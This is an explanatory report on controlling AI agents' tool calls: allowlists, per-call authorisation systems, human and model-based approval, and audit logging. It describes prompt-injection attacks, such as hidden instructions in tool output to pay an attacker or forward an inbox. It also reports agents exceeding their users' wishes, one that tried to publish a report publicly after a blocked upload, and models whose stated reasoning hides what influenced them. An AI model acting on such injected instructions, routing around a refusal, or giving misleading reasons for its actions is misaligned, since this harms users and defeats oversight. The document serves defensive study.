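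The products also handle policy failures differently. GitHub's managed settings block a server if the policy is malformed or the software cannot verify it. Codex continues without its cloud policy if it has no valid stored copy and cannot fetch the policy, so a network failure can remove the restriction. An organisation that needs the restriction to apply at all times would also put the list in a system file on each machine.

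Microsoft's Power Platform, which staff use to build apps and agents, has several overlapping controls. One of them, *Data policies*, lets an administrator block a connector, which is a packaged connection to an outside service. People can then no longer build with that connector, and running agents fail when they try to use it. A policy change usually takes full effect within an hour but can take up to 24 hours in the largest organisations. Until then, an agent may still reach the blocked service.

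The newer advanced connector policies replace the old categories with a single allowlist. Microsoft announced their general availability in June 2026, with control over individual actions and MCP servers. But according to a later update in the copy of the customer notice on itelio's website, Microsoft has disabled the feature and will announce a new date. Administrators should check whether it works in their organisation before relying on it. The policies do not cover custom connectors, for which Microsoft refers customers to the older data policies.

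Microsoft is also introducing a tools page in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, for a limited group of customers, that works more like a blocklist. Administrators see whether each tool is available or blocked, and block the ones they do not want.

The AEPD's second layer is harder to set up with these products than the first. Claude Code does not yet support different centrally delivered settings for different groups, but an administrator can place a different file of permitted servers on each group's machines. Codex can apply different policies to different groups, and ChatGPT Enterprise can assign apps by role. However, these controls vary by group or role rather than by purpose. An employee who books trips and also prepares salary letters belongs to one group but needs two lists, so the company would have to give this person two separately configured agents.

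### When a listed tool reaches further than its entry

An allowlist records a decision about a tool as it was when it was assessed. The line added to postmark-mcp changed what the tool did without changing its name or purpose. Pinning an earlier version would have protected a company from this change, but a company that first installed and pinned the package after version 1.0.16 came out would have pinned the malicious code.

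Other defences would have missed postmark-mcp's copying of e-mails. Microsoft compares a tool's description with the approved one when an agent connects, but a program can start copying e-mails while its description stays the same. Limiting network destinations would not have helped, because the copy went through Postmark's own service to one extra addressee. The AEPD recommends "golden tests", which repeat a fixed set of inputs and compare the results with known correct ones. These find many accidental changes, but postmark-mcp's reply did not mention the copy, so a test that checked only the reply would have passed.

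A pinned tool does not receive security fixes until someone approves them. The AEPD wants organisations to decide when each update goes into use and to be able to return to the previous version. They can do this for software on their own machines. If an outside company operates the service, that company can replace the program at any time, and the customer can pin only the description and the contract.

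A web browser is a harder case for an allowlist, because one entry gives the agent access to every website. A shell, a program that carries out typed commands, is similar if it has network access. Someone reading a list that includes either one learns almost nothing about where the data may go. Claude Code's built-in connection to Chrome does not need an entry, because built-in servers skip the allowlist check, but an administrator can still put it on the blocklist. If the organisation instead deploys a fixed set of servers, Claude Code blocks the browser connection in terminal sessions unless the administrator permits it.

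The entry for a browser or shell therefore needs a list of destinations too. Codex lets administrators restrict which domains commands can reach, prevent the agent from using a browser or controlling the whole computer, and limit web searches to stored results. The AEPD describes restricted terminals in which the agent can use only pre-authorised commands, services and network connections. Even with a list of permitted domains, the agent can still post confidential text publicly if the list includes a site where anyone can publish, such as a code-sharing platform.

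A listed service may also call unlisted ones. Suppose the company gives up on translating the diet note and sends it to the hotel booking server in English. The operator of that server may forward the note to a translation service, perhaps the one that the company's runtime blocked. The runtime can check only the call to the booking server, which is permitted. Microsoft prevents this on servers it hosts by restricting their outgoing connections. With an outside operator, the company depends on the contract, including its terms on sub-processors.

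### What strict lists cost

One objection to a strict list is that it removes much of what makes an agent useful, which is its ability to deal with situations nobody planned for. If the hotel in Lisbon accepts bookings only through a small local service, an agent with the policy above cannot book it, though a clerk could have done so by telephone. A strict list can also weaken control, because employees who find the approved agent too limited may build their own, which no list covers.

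Supporters of strict lists can reply that access can widen over time. The AEPD suggests an incremental approach that starts with low-risk processing and a limited number of cases, or with systems that similar organisations have already used. An agent may start by only observing how people work. In the travel example, the company could first let the agent search for flights, then allow bookings after some months without errors, and add more hotels as travellers ask for them.

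This reply is convincing for an agent's powers over services that the company has already assessed. It is weaker for new services, because the agent's reliability is separate from the reliability of the services it calls. If the agent has chosen sensibly among three translation services for a year, the company has learned something about the agent's judgment, but not how long a fourth service keeps the texts it receives. The agent's good conduct is therefore a reason to let it do more with the services on the list, but not to let it search a registry freely.

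New services must be approved before agents can use them, so the speed of approval largely determines how much a strict list delays work. At Microsoft, employees who connect to an unapproved server get a reminder and a way to register it. The company's stated goal is to go further and block direct calls to unknown servers until an automated process has vetted them. It also wants to re-review changed tools in minutes instead of days.

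Even a fast review may not be worthwhile for a service that an organisation needs only once. For example, reading the contract of a small booking service in Lisbon may cost more than the hotel room. In such cases, a company can have a person make the booking, or let the agent call unassessed services as long as the calls contain no personal or confidential data. The second option requires software that checks the contents of each call.

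## Checking each call: rules, data flows and human approval

An allowlist sets which tools an agent may call, but a permitted tool can still do harm if the agent gives it the wrong values. If the company adds a payment tool to the travel agent's allowlist so that it can pay the Lisbon hotel's €200 deposit, the agent could also use that tool to pay a thief. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that searches for flights to Paris. The search tool's reply contains a hidden instruction to authorise a $500 payment to an attacker, which an agent with loose rules may follow.

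Zhang and colleagues recommend complete mediation, a principle from 1975 under which a system checks every access to a resource, not only the first. An agent that has paid one genuine invoice would still have to pass a check before paying the next one.

### Authorising a single call

Authorising a call means deciding that an agent may make it with the given values at that point in its work. The decision has four parts.

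- Task: the user's request requires this call now.
- Parameters: the values stay within set limits, such as an amount of at most €200.
- Origin: each sensitive value comes from a source entitled to supply it.
- Destination: the receiving party may have the data in the call.

A second payment of the deposit fails the task check because the employee asked for only one. A payment of €2,000 fails the parameter check because the amount is wrong. If the agent takes the account number from a stranger's e-mail, the payment fails the origin check, even though the tool and the amount are correct. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this "within-tool hijacking". A translation request that includes the employee's diagnosis fails the destination check, even if the agent copied every word correctly from the calendar.

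Limits on parameters are the easiest to check, and the AEPD recommends giving parameters rigid formats. The company could replace the free text about meals with a fixed list of diets, which would leave the agent no place to put the employee's name. This works only where someone can list the useful values in advance.

Origin is harder to check, because outsiders legitimately influence what an agent does. The hotel may write, "Please send dietary requests to the kitchen's address, not to reception." This could be an honest request or an attempt to get the employee's medical details. Li and colleagues describe a website that e-mails a one-time code and asks the agent to enter it on a confirmation page. An agent that ignored all outside instructions could not log in to such a site. A check therefore has to limit what outside text can influence instead of discarding the text.

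### ToolFence: rules derived from the request

ToolFence is a research system that writes a new set of rules for each request. For example, the employee might write, "Pay the €200 deposit to the account in the hotel's booking confirmation."

1. A separate model receives this request and the company's reviewed tool descriptions, and nothing else. The agent has not yet opened any message or web page, so no outsider can influence this step.
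2. The model writes a permission for each call it expects the task to need. The permission names the tool, the type of effect and the number of uses, and sets a rule for each parameter. The request itself fixes the amount. The account number has to come from a named source, here the output of the booking tool. The agent may freely choose any parameter that is not sensitive.
3. The agent starts work. ToolFence stores the tools' outputs as evidence from which the agent may take values, but an output can never create a permission.
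4. When the agent requests the payment, ordinary code checks the tool, the stage of the task, the amount, the source of the account number and whether a use remains. If everything matches, the code reserves the use and lets the payment go ahead. It refuses a different account or a second payment.
5. If no permission covers a call, another separate model reviews it and may approve a new, narrow permission. The agent then has to request the call again and pass the same check.

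An e-mail claiming that the hotel has changed banks does not affect the payment, even if the agent believes it. But ToolFence checks where a value came from, not whether it is true, so if an attacker has altered the booking confirmation, the payment goes through. In one experiment, ToolFence wrongly accepted five calls, all from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord".

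The text of a message would normally be a parameter that the agent may choose freely, so ToolFence could ensure that the diet note goes to the right hotel, but not that the agent leaves out the diagnosis.

### Progent: policies that cannot grow unnoticed

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses written policies, which are lists of rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its parameters, for example "allow `send_slack_msg` when the recipient is alice". Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

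In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail. The e-mail asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, which requires more tools. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Alice's e-mail and the attacker's message both reach the model as tool output, and following either would require adding permissions.

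Progent compares the calls allowed before and after a policy change instead of relying on wording. A new policy takes effect automatically only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow. Otherwise, it needs approval. A solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, checks this for all possible parameter values. Without approval, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow, even if an attacker has deceived the model that proposes the changes.

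The guarantee does not cover mistakes in the first policy or in an approval, or cases where an attacker persuades an agent to choose badly among permitted options. Shi and colleagues left out two test attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it, and that a human would not notice either. This gap matters for a company whose agent chooses its own services, because a service can use a misleading description to get the agent to choose it without breaking a rule.

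### CaMeL: following the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them wherever the data go. CaMeL, a design from 2025, applies this to agents. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second, quarantined model processes untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it.

In the travel example, the label on the employee's diagnosis could name the hotel as a permitted reader but not the translation company. The interpreter would block any attempt to send the translation company text derived from the diagnosis. This makes CaMeL better suited to the Lisbon problem than a rule about recipients alone, if the labels are right. FIDES, a related design, tracks labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness. Shi and colleagues point out that someone must first assign those labels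 to the data sources.

Christodorescu and colleagues see an advantage in having the agent write its plan as code, because existing program analysis methods can then show where data would flow. They add that this assumes the tools have clear meanings. Software can determine what a call to `book_room` will do, but not what a mouse click at a certain point on the screen will do.

### Test results

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, with hostile instructions in the tool outputs. They used ASB with hostile tool outputs and false entries in the agent's memory. In AgentLAB, attacks unfold over many steps, and in MCPTox they are hidden in tool descriptions. The table gives percentages for agents running on the model Qwen3-max. The CaMeL figures come from Li and colleagues' own runs, not from its developers.

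| Test set | Successful attacks: no defence | ToolFence | CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack: no defence | ToolFence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 43.1 |
| ASB | 40.2 | 4.2 | 10.4 | 71.5 | 67.2 | 45.3 |
| AgentLAB | 76.3 | 29.4 | 35.2 | 62.4 | 61.1 | 40.1 |
| MCPTox | 38.1 | 6.1 | 12.3 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 44.4 |

Under attack, the agent completed 62.1% of AgentDojo tasks with ToolFence and 55.2% without it, since an agent that ignores a diversion can finish its work. ToolFence still has a serious weakness against the long attacks in AgentLAB. Attackers plant false records that make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model sometimes grants overly broad permissions.

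Li and colleagues removed parts of ToolFence one at a time to see which ones provide the protection, using the model Llama3.3-70B on ASB. Without the rules on parameter values, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Permitting a tool, even when a model does so for a single task, is thus a much weaker control than permitting it only with particular values.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share was 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. They report that task completion stayed close to the undefended level on both. These figures are not comparable with ToolFence's, because the models and the selection of attacks differ. In these runs, Progent automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user, so the results measure how well GPT-4o writes rules rather than how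 much the approval step helps. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Checks on single calls can miss a danger that arises from several permissions together. The AEPD recommends the "Rule of 2" as a minimum test for this. It began in 2021 as a rule for browser security, and several authors, including Meta, have adapted it for agents. In the AEPD's version, an agent should not have all three of these properties at once:

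- it processes input that nobody has vetted;
- it can reach sensitive information;
- it acts automatically, inside or outside the organisation.

The AEPD's example is an agent that answers e-mail. It accepts messages from anyone, has unrestricted access to sensitive information on the user's systems and sends replies by itself. Each ability is useful, but together they let a stranger e-mail the agent and get confidential data in reply. The AEPD would not allow this configuration. It also counts changing the agent's long-term memory and copying sensitive information to another internal store as actions, so blocking outgoing mail would not be enough.

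An organisation can remove any one of the properties. If the agent reads unvetted messages and sensitive files, a person has to supervise its actions. If it reads sensitive files and acts alone, the organisation has to guarantee the integrity and security of its input. If it reads unvetted messages and acts alone, it must have no access to sensitive or personal data.

The travel agent breaks the rule even though all its tools are on the allowlist, because it reads messages from hotels, has access to calendar notes about the employee's illness and sends messages itself. The company cannot vet every hotel's messages, but it could have someone approve what the agent sends, or hide the calendar notes from the agent and let the employee tell the hotel about the diet.

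Passing the test does not make an agent lawful or safe. The AEPD describes the rule as a starting point focused on cybersecurity. A payroll agent that reads only verified internal records may pass the test and still act on outdated data, or send a supplier more personal information than the supplier needs.

A company might also pass by dividing the work, so that one agent reads the hotel's messages and another has the sensitive data. The danger returns if the agents exchange information. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a way to find such combinations before the agents are deployed, by examining what an agent could bring about through its own permissions and through all the agents it can influence. For example, an agent without access to confidential files may have the authority to approve another agent's access.

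Parisel arranges the organisation's resources in a tree, with the company at the top and its departments below. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both. For resources in different departments, that unit is the company (D = 0) and the distance is 0.5. For two resources that share only a department (D = 1), it is 0.125. A weight between 1 and 2 then increases the distance for more sensitive resources.

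One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. For a shared resource, Parisel takes the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. If that distance reaches a threshold chosen by the organisation, the analysis records a link. Suppose the travel agent saves booking summaries in the travel department's folder. A payroll agent reads the folder to reimburse expenses, and it also reads salary records in the finance department. If the salary records have a weight of 1.75, the largest distance is 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875. With a threshold of 0.5, the analysis would record a link between an agent that reads strangers' messages and one that handles salaries.

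The link shows only that data could flow between two agents, so the method can flag pairs that never cause trouble. It can also overlook harm within one department, where two agents passing health records to each other would score only 0.25 even at the highest weight. Parisel leaves interactions at a shared resource to ordinary access controls. The analysis is a design tool with an illustrative example, and its value in a working company is unproven.

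### When a person should approve a call

The AEPD wants designers to define in advance which actions need human approval, and names four triggers.

- High impact, such as editing sensitive data or taking a final decision in health care.
- Irreversible effects, such as deleting data permanently, sending a communication or making a payment.
- Unusual behaviour, such as using a database outside the agent's area of work.
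- Limits set by the user, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

The trigger for irreversible effects, if read literally, covers most of what the travel agent does. The company cannot take back the diet note once the hotel or the translator has read it. But if every message needs approval, the employee may spend as long approving messages as they would have spent booking the trip themselves. The company therefore has to choose which messages need approval. For example, it could require approval for each message that contains personal data and let the agent ask about room prices without approval.

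An approval is meaningful only if the person can judge the action and stop it. The AEPD looks for authority to change the outcome, suitable training, independence from pressure and care in using that authority. The person also needs a technical means to intervene in time, information about the data and the consequences, and enough time for each decision. For decisions that greatly affect people's rights, the AEPD suggests that two people check independently.

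If the travelling employee is shown only the prompt "Allow `quick_translate`?", they can refuse, but they see neither the text nor the service's terms. Clicking "yes" cannot replace the assessment that should happen before a service is added to the service catalogue. Showing the employee the exact text and asking whether the hotel may have it is more useful, because they can answer that question.

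Many approval prompts give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents an approval screen that links the proposed call to the agent's earlier actions and shows what they would do together. This could show the user that a harmless-looking message would complete a disclosure.

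### Approval fatigue

People approve nearly all of the permission requests that agents make. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Amazon's coding agent Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls in a one-week sample, and users approved 97.1% of those requests (Giri and Raina, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, 2026).

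These rates alone do not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. An experiment with Claude Code provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use it and replaced one ordinary prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own code. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the hastier ones. Anthropic was comparing the testers with its own product, but a rate this low is hard to explain by the set-up alone.

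Interviews suggest the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. Growing trust in better code could explain part of this, but the reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests habit. Reviewing code is slower than answering a permission prompt, so this finding supports the others only indirectly.

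Some users turn off the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 13.4% of Kiro sessions in the sample began with every tool trusted. So a company that relies on frequent prompts may end up with no check at all.

### Models that review calls instead of people

Vendors now use a model to review many of these calls. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow harmless actions such as reading a file, and a model checks the remaining calls. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking, then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the tools' outputs, which might contain a prompt injection. If the model blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must consult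 the user. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026.

In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, which used harder cases, the reviewing model missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, one user had said "Clean up the PR" but had not said that the agent could overwrite the project's history.

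Hiding tool outputs from the reviewer also has a drawback. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. ToolFence can check this because it records the source of each sensitive value. The two approaches therefore catch different errors, and an organisation could use both.

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use hidden instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the test provides little evidence about the reviewer. It provides more about OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. OpenAI has since released a new version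 of that review.

Kiro's "Approve for me", launched in November 2026, uses a model to classify actions. It runs those classified as safe, blocks those classified as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user. In a week of internal use at Amazon, permission rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the rest. About 2% of the reviewed actions went to the user and under 1% were blocked. Giri and Raina don't report how many dangerous actions the model let through, so the drop in prompts doesn't show that protection improved.

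### What the checks cost

A strict check refuses some calls that a task needs. When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's ability to add permissions during a task, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an undefended agent. CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo was about 23 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's, even without an attack. One possible reason is that a program written in advance works poorly for tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. Anthropic's reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000, which would be about two in a session with 500 calls.

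A refusal can also create a new risk if the agent looks for a way around it, as practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?*. A failed call can have the same effect. At Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Refusal messages should therefore include permitted alternatives, and the runtime has to check these as strictly as the original call.

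The delay from checking calls depends on how often the checks call a model. On 200 AgentDojo cases, an undefended agent took 6.3 seconds on average, compared with 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL. Four extra seconds hardly matter for a hotel booking, but more than a minute would be a problem in a conversation with a customer. ToolFence saves time by using ordinary code to decide most calls. A variant in which a model judged every call took 3.6 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 1.8 times for the full system, and let slightly more attacks succeed.

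Writing the rules by hand avoids the model's errors but takes work. Shi and colleagues reduced successful attacks in the ASB test set to zero with hand-written rules, but the set has a limited number of known tasks. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that rules are harder to write for an office because an agent there has no fixed purpose for which a developer could write permissions once, and users often leave out details. If someone asks an agent to comment on an issue in a project, the agent needs write access to one comment box. If the next request is to summarise the issue, it needs different permissions, and by then its input may contain text from strangers.

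Models can write such rules quickly, but they make mistakes. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved attacker's tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of harmless tools. Shi and colleagues doubt a human could have told them apart without knowing which were trusted. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make errors when they write policies and because a hostile tool output may cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver in Progent's current version prevents the rules from being loosened unnoticed, but someone still has to decide whether to allow the change and may approve it out of habit. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates loosened the rules, so that person has far fewer decisions to make than if they were prompted for every call.

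An organisation can reduce both the work and the errors by writing a few fixed prohibitions itself and leaving the details of each task to a model. Progent supports this by applying general policies before the task's own rules, so no model-written rule can permit what a general policy forbids. For example, if the travel company prohibited all payments above €500, a model could still approve a €200 payment to the wrong account but not a €20,000 one.

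## Traceability: records that show what was called, with which data and why

An employee back from Lisbon may ask the company who has learned about their coeliac disease. By then the booking is weeks old and nobody watched the agent make it, so the company can answer only if its runtime recorded the calls as the agent made them. Checking individual calls beforehand prevents some mistakes, but it doesn't show where the data went.

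Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which services an agent called, with which data and why. The AEPD defines data as traceable when the organisation can find out where they came from, who changed them and when, and who later used them, for what purpose and on what legal basis. The agency adds that traceability becomes more valuable as more parties take part. Several parties are involved, for example, when an agent passes one diet note through a model, a translator and a hotel.

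### Logs, traces, provenance and audits

A log is a list of events that one program writes in the order they happen. The runtime, the model's host and the hotel's booking server each keep their own log. A trace links all the steps and tool calls in one task, so the trace of the Lisbon booking runs from reading the calendar to the last message to the hotel.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. The Portuguese words for "gluten-free" in the hotel's inbox, for example, came from a calendar entry, which the model shortened and a translation service translated. An audit checks such records against a standard and is preferably done by someone who did not run the task. For example, the company's data protection officer might pick twenty trips and compare the services called with the service catalogue.

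Even a complete trace may not show where a piece of information came from. Suppose the model's input contained the calendar entry and an e-mail in which the hotel asked about allergies, and the model then wrote, "One guest needs gluten-free meals." The trace contains both texts and the sentence, but it doesn't show which text the sentence came from.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents' records, distinguishes information that influences an agent's step from information that supports its claims. The hotel's e-mail probably prompted the translation, but the calendar entry, not the e-mail, is evidence of someone's diet. A false entry in an agent's memory can likewise cause an action without supporting any claim.

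The survey represents a run as a graph, in which data and steps are points and each connection has a type. It then derives a smaller view that keeps only the connections between claims and their evidence. If content could have flowed from a source to a claim but the records don't establish that the source supports the claim, the link counts only as a "candidate". Runs with different steps can produce the same smaller view, so a company that keeps only this view cannot work out which steps its agent took.

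The relation that matters depends on the question. The company has to follow the content to find out who received the diagnosis, but it also has to look for influences when it asks why the agent booked the wrong hotel.

### A record of the translation call

A record of a tool call should answer six questions.

1. Which service received the call, and which version of the tool was running?
2. When did the call take place?
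3. Which data did the agent send, and where did they come from?
4. For what purpose did it send them?
5. Under which rule did the runtime let the call through?
6. What was the result?

Identifying whom the agent made the call for raises separate problems. The following invented record covers the translation under the travel policy described earlier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trace and step | Trip 1187, step 6 of 9 |
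| Time | 24 November 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:14:08 UTC |
| Agent and user | Travel agent 3.1, for employee E-4471 (a pseudonym) |
| Recipient | Contracted translation company, with its legal name and the country where it stores texts |
| Tool and version | `translate_text`, description approved on 10 November |
| Data sent | "One guest needs gluten-free meals", in separate storage under number C-882 |
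| Kind of data | Possible health data, no name |
| Origin | Note in the calendar entry for Lisbon (step 1), shortened by the model |
| Purpose | Business travel: meals during the hotel stay |
| Rule | Travel policy, version 7, Rule 1: allowed, no approval needed |
| Result | Success; Portuguese text in separate storage under number C-883 |
| Further use | Sent to the hotel in step 7 |
| Reason given by the model | "The hotel's kitchen works in Portuguese" |
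| Deletion | Texts: 60 days after the trip. Other fields: three years |

The runtime can fill in most fields without input from the model. It has the time, tool, rule and result, and it can copy the recipient's legal name from the service catalogue and the purpose from the policy. The kind of data is harder to record, because ordinary code does not reliably recognise a diagnosis. The AEPD suggests filtering data sent to outside parties, for instance with small language models that detect special categories of data. Such filters make mistakes, so the recorded kind of data is an estimate.

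The origin field is only as reliable as the software that tracks the data. A runtime that follows values through a task, as ToolFence and CaMeL do, can fill it in. Without one, the company can record only which texts the model had in its input.

Refused calls need records too. When the runtime blocks `quick_translate`, the record contains the address of the service, the text the agent tried to send and the rule that blocked the call. Several refusals in a row may mean that the agent is trying to bypass the allowlist, or that the list lacks a service people need. The AEPD recommends alerts for recorded events such as repeated failed attempts to call a tool, so that a person can take over.

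In the original Lisbon booking, with no allowlist, the runtime could have recorded the unknown translator's network address and the text sent to it. The runtime could not have recorded the recipient's legal name, the country or the rule, because nobody had determined them. An auditor who searches for records with these gaps will find the unassessed services quickly, though only after those services have received the data.

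### What common formats leave out

Many companies base these records on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats so that software from different makers can read the same logs and traces. A trace consists of spans that share a trace number, and each span records one operation with its start and end.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for running a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add fields for the conversation and for the agent's name, ID and version. The table compares both, as of April 2026, with the six questions.

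| Question | Available fields | Not provided for |
|---|---|---|
| Service and version | Tool name, type and description; version of the agent | Version of the tool; the recipient's legal name and country |
| Time | Start and end of the span | |
| Data | Parameters, if the developer turns them on | Origin of each value |
| Purpose | None | Purpose |
| Rule | None | Rule, decision and approval |
| Result | Type of error; the content returned, if the developer turns it on | |

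The only field that every tool span must have is the operation name, `execute_tool`. The conventions only recommend including the tool's name, so a record can conform without identifying the tool. Calls through the Model Context Protocol may also appear under that protocol's separate conventions.

Parameters and results are not recorded by default because they may be sensitive, and OpenTelemetry warns of this for both fields. With the default settings, the travel company would learn that its agent called `translate_text` at 09:14 and that the call succeeded, but not whether the text contained the employee's name. For systems in daily use that handle sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the content elsewhere, with its own access rights, and putting only a reference in the trace, as in the record above.

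A company can add fields for the purpose, the rule and the recipient. Software from other makers will store these fields but won't be able to interpret them, so the company loses part of the benefit of a common format. The format is also unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release.

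The fields suit programmers who want to find out why an agent failed. TinyFish, a vendor in this area, argues that an auditor looking at the same run needs other information: who authorised the agent to act, under what constraints, and whether the constraints held. This criticism is fair, because an auditor who arrives a year later cannot ask a colleague which rules were in force, as a programmer usually can after a week.

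Wang and colleagues found similar gaps in research. Few systems in the 71 works they reviewed combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as fault-finding, safety and audit. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the whole chain from source to outcome, so buyers cannot use a benchmark score to compare how complete products' records are. The works also rarely report traces that reveal whether they were altered later. The survey started from fifteen chosen works and followed citations, so it may have missed better systems, particularly commercial ones.

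### Making changes to a record visible

A log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. A tamper-evident log, usually built with a hash chain, lets others detect changes but does not prevent them.

A hash function H turns any text into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can in practice find a second text that gives it too. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

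h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

The chain begins with an agreed starting value, h(0). Suppose the travel agent's log has three entries, and in this run the agent gave the translator too much information. The short hashes are invented; SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes of 64 characters.

| i | record(i) | h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_event`: Lisbon meeting | H(h(0), record(1)) = 7c1e |
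| 2 | `translate_text`: "Eva Lind has coeliac disease" | H(7c1e, record(2)) = a94b |
| 3 | `message_hotel`: Portuguese text | H(a94b, record(3)) = 05d2 |

An administrator who wants to hide the disclosure replaces the text in the second entry with "One guest needs gluten-free meals". Anyone who recalculates the hash from 7c1e and the new text gets 3f60 instead of a94b, so the change is visible.

The administrator could also replace a94b with 3f60. Then the third entry no longer fits, because H(3f60, record(3)) is e817 but the log contains 05d2. To hide the change, the administrator has to recalculate every later hash, which a computer does in moments and which makes the chain consistent again.

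The method therefore works against an insider only if someone else holds a copy of a later hash. If the company had sent 05d2 to an outside auditor on the day of the booking, the auditor would see that the log now ends in e817 and know that someone had changed at least one of the three entries, but not which one or what it had contained. With the same copy, the auditor could also detect a missing last entry, which is otherwise undetectable because the remaining chain would still be valid. Entries the company adds later stay unprotected until it sends another hash.

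A hash chain cannot detect a call that nobody recorded. If the runtime fails to log the translation, or an employee runs an agent outside the company's runtime, every hash in the log will still be correct. The hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent would also have been missing from the log, since the tool never reported them. An entry that was false when the runtime wrote it, such as one with the wrong recipient, also gets a valid hash.

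To find calls missing from the agent's log, the company needs a second record that the agent's runtime does not write, such as the network's connection log or a supplier's invoice. If the translation company charges for 41 requests in November and the agent's log contains 40, someone should look for the missing one. This comparison only works for services the company knows about or whose traffic passes through its network.

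### Why the model's stated reason is not the cause

The record of the translation call includes a reason that the model generated. Like any other model output, this reason may be incomplete. It may leave out what changed the model's choice, so a reader who takes it as the explanation for the call may be misled.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In most cases, then, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

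The percentages don't carry over, because newer models have replaced both of these models and choosing a translation service is a different task from answering an exam question. The weakness still matters for agents that choose services, because the operator's description of a service can act as a hint. The model might pick a translator because its description includes "always use this tool first" and then explain the choice by saying that the hotel's kitchen works in Portuguese. That could be true of the kitchen without being the reason the model sent the note to this translator.

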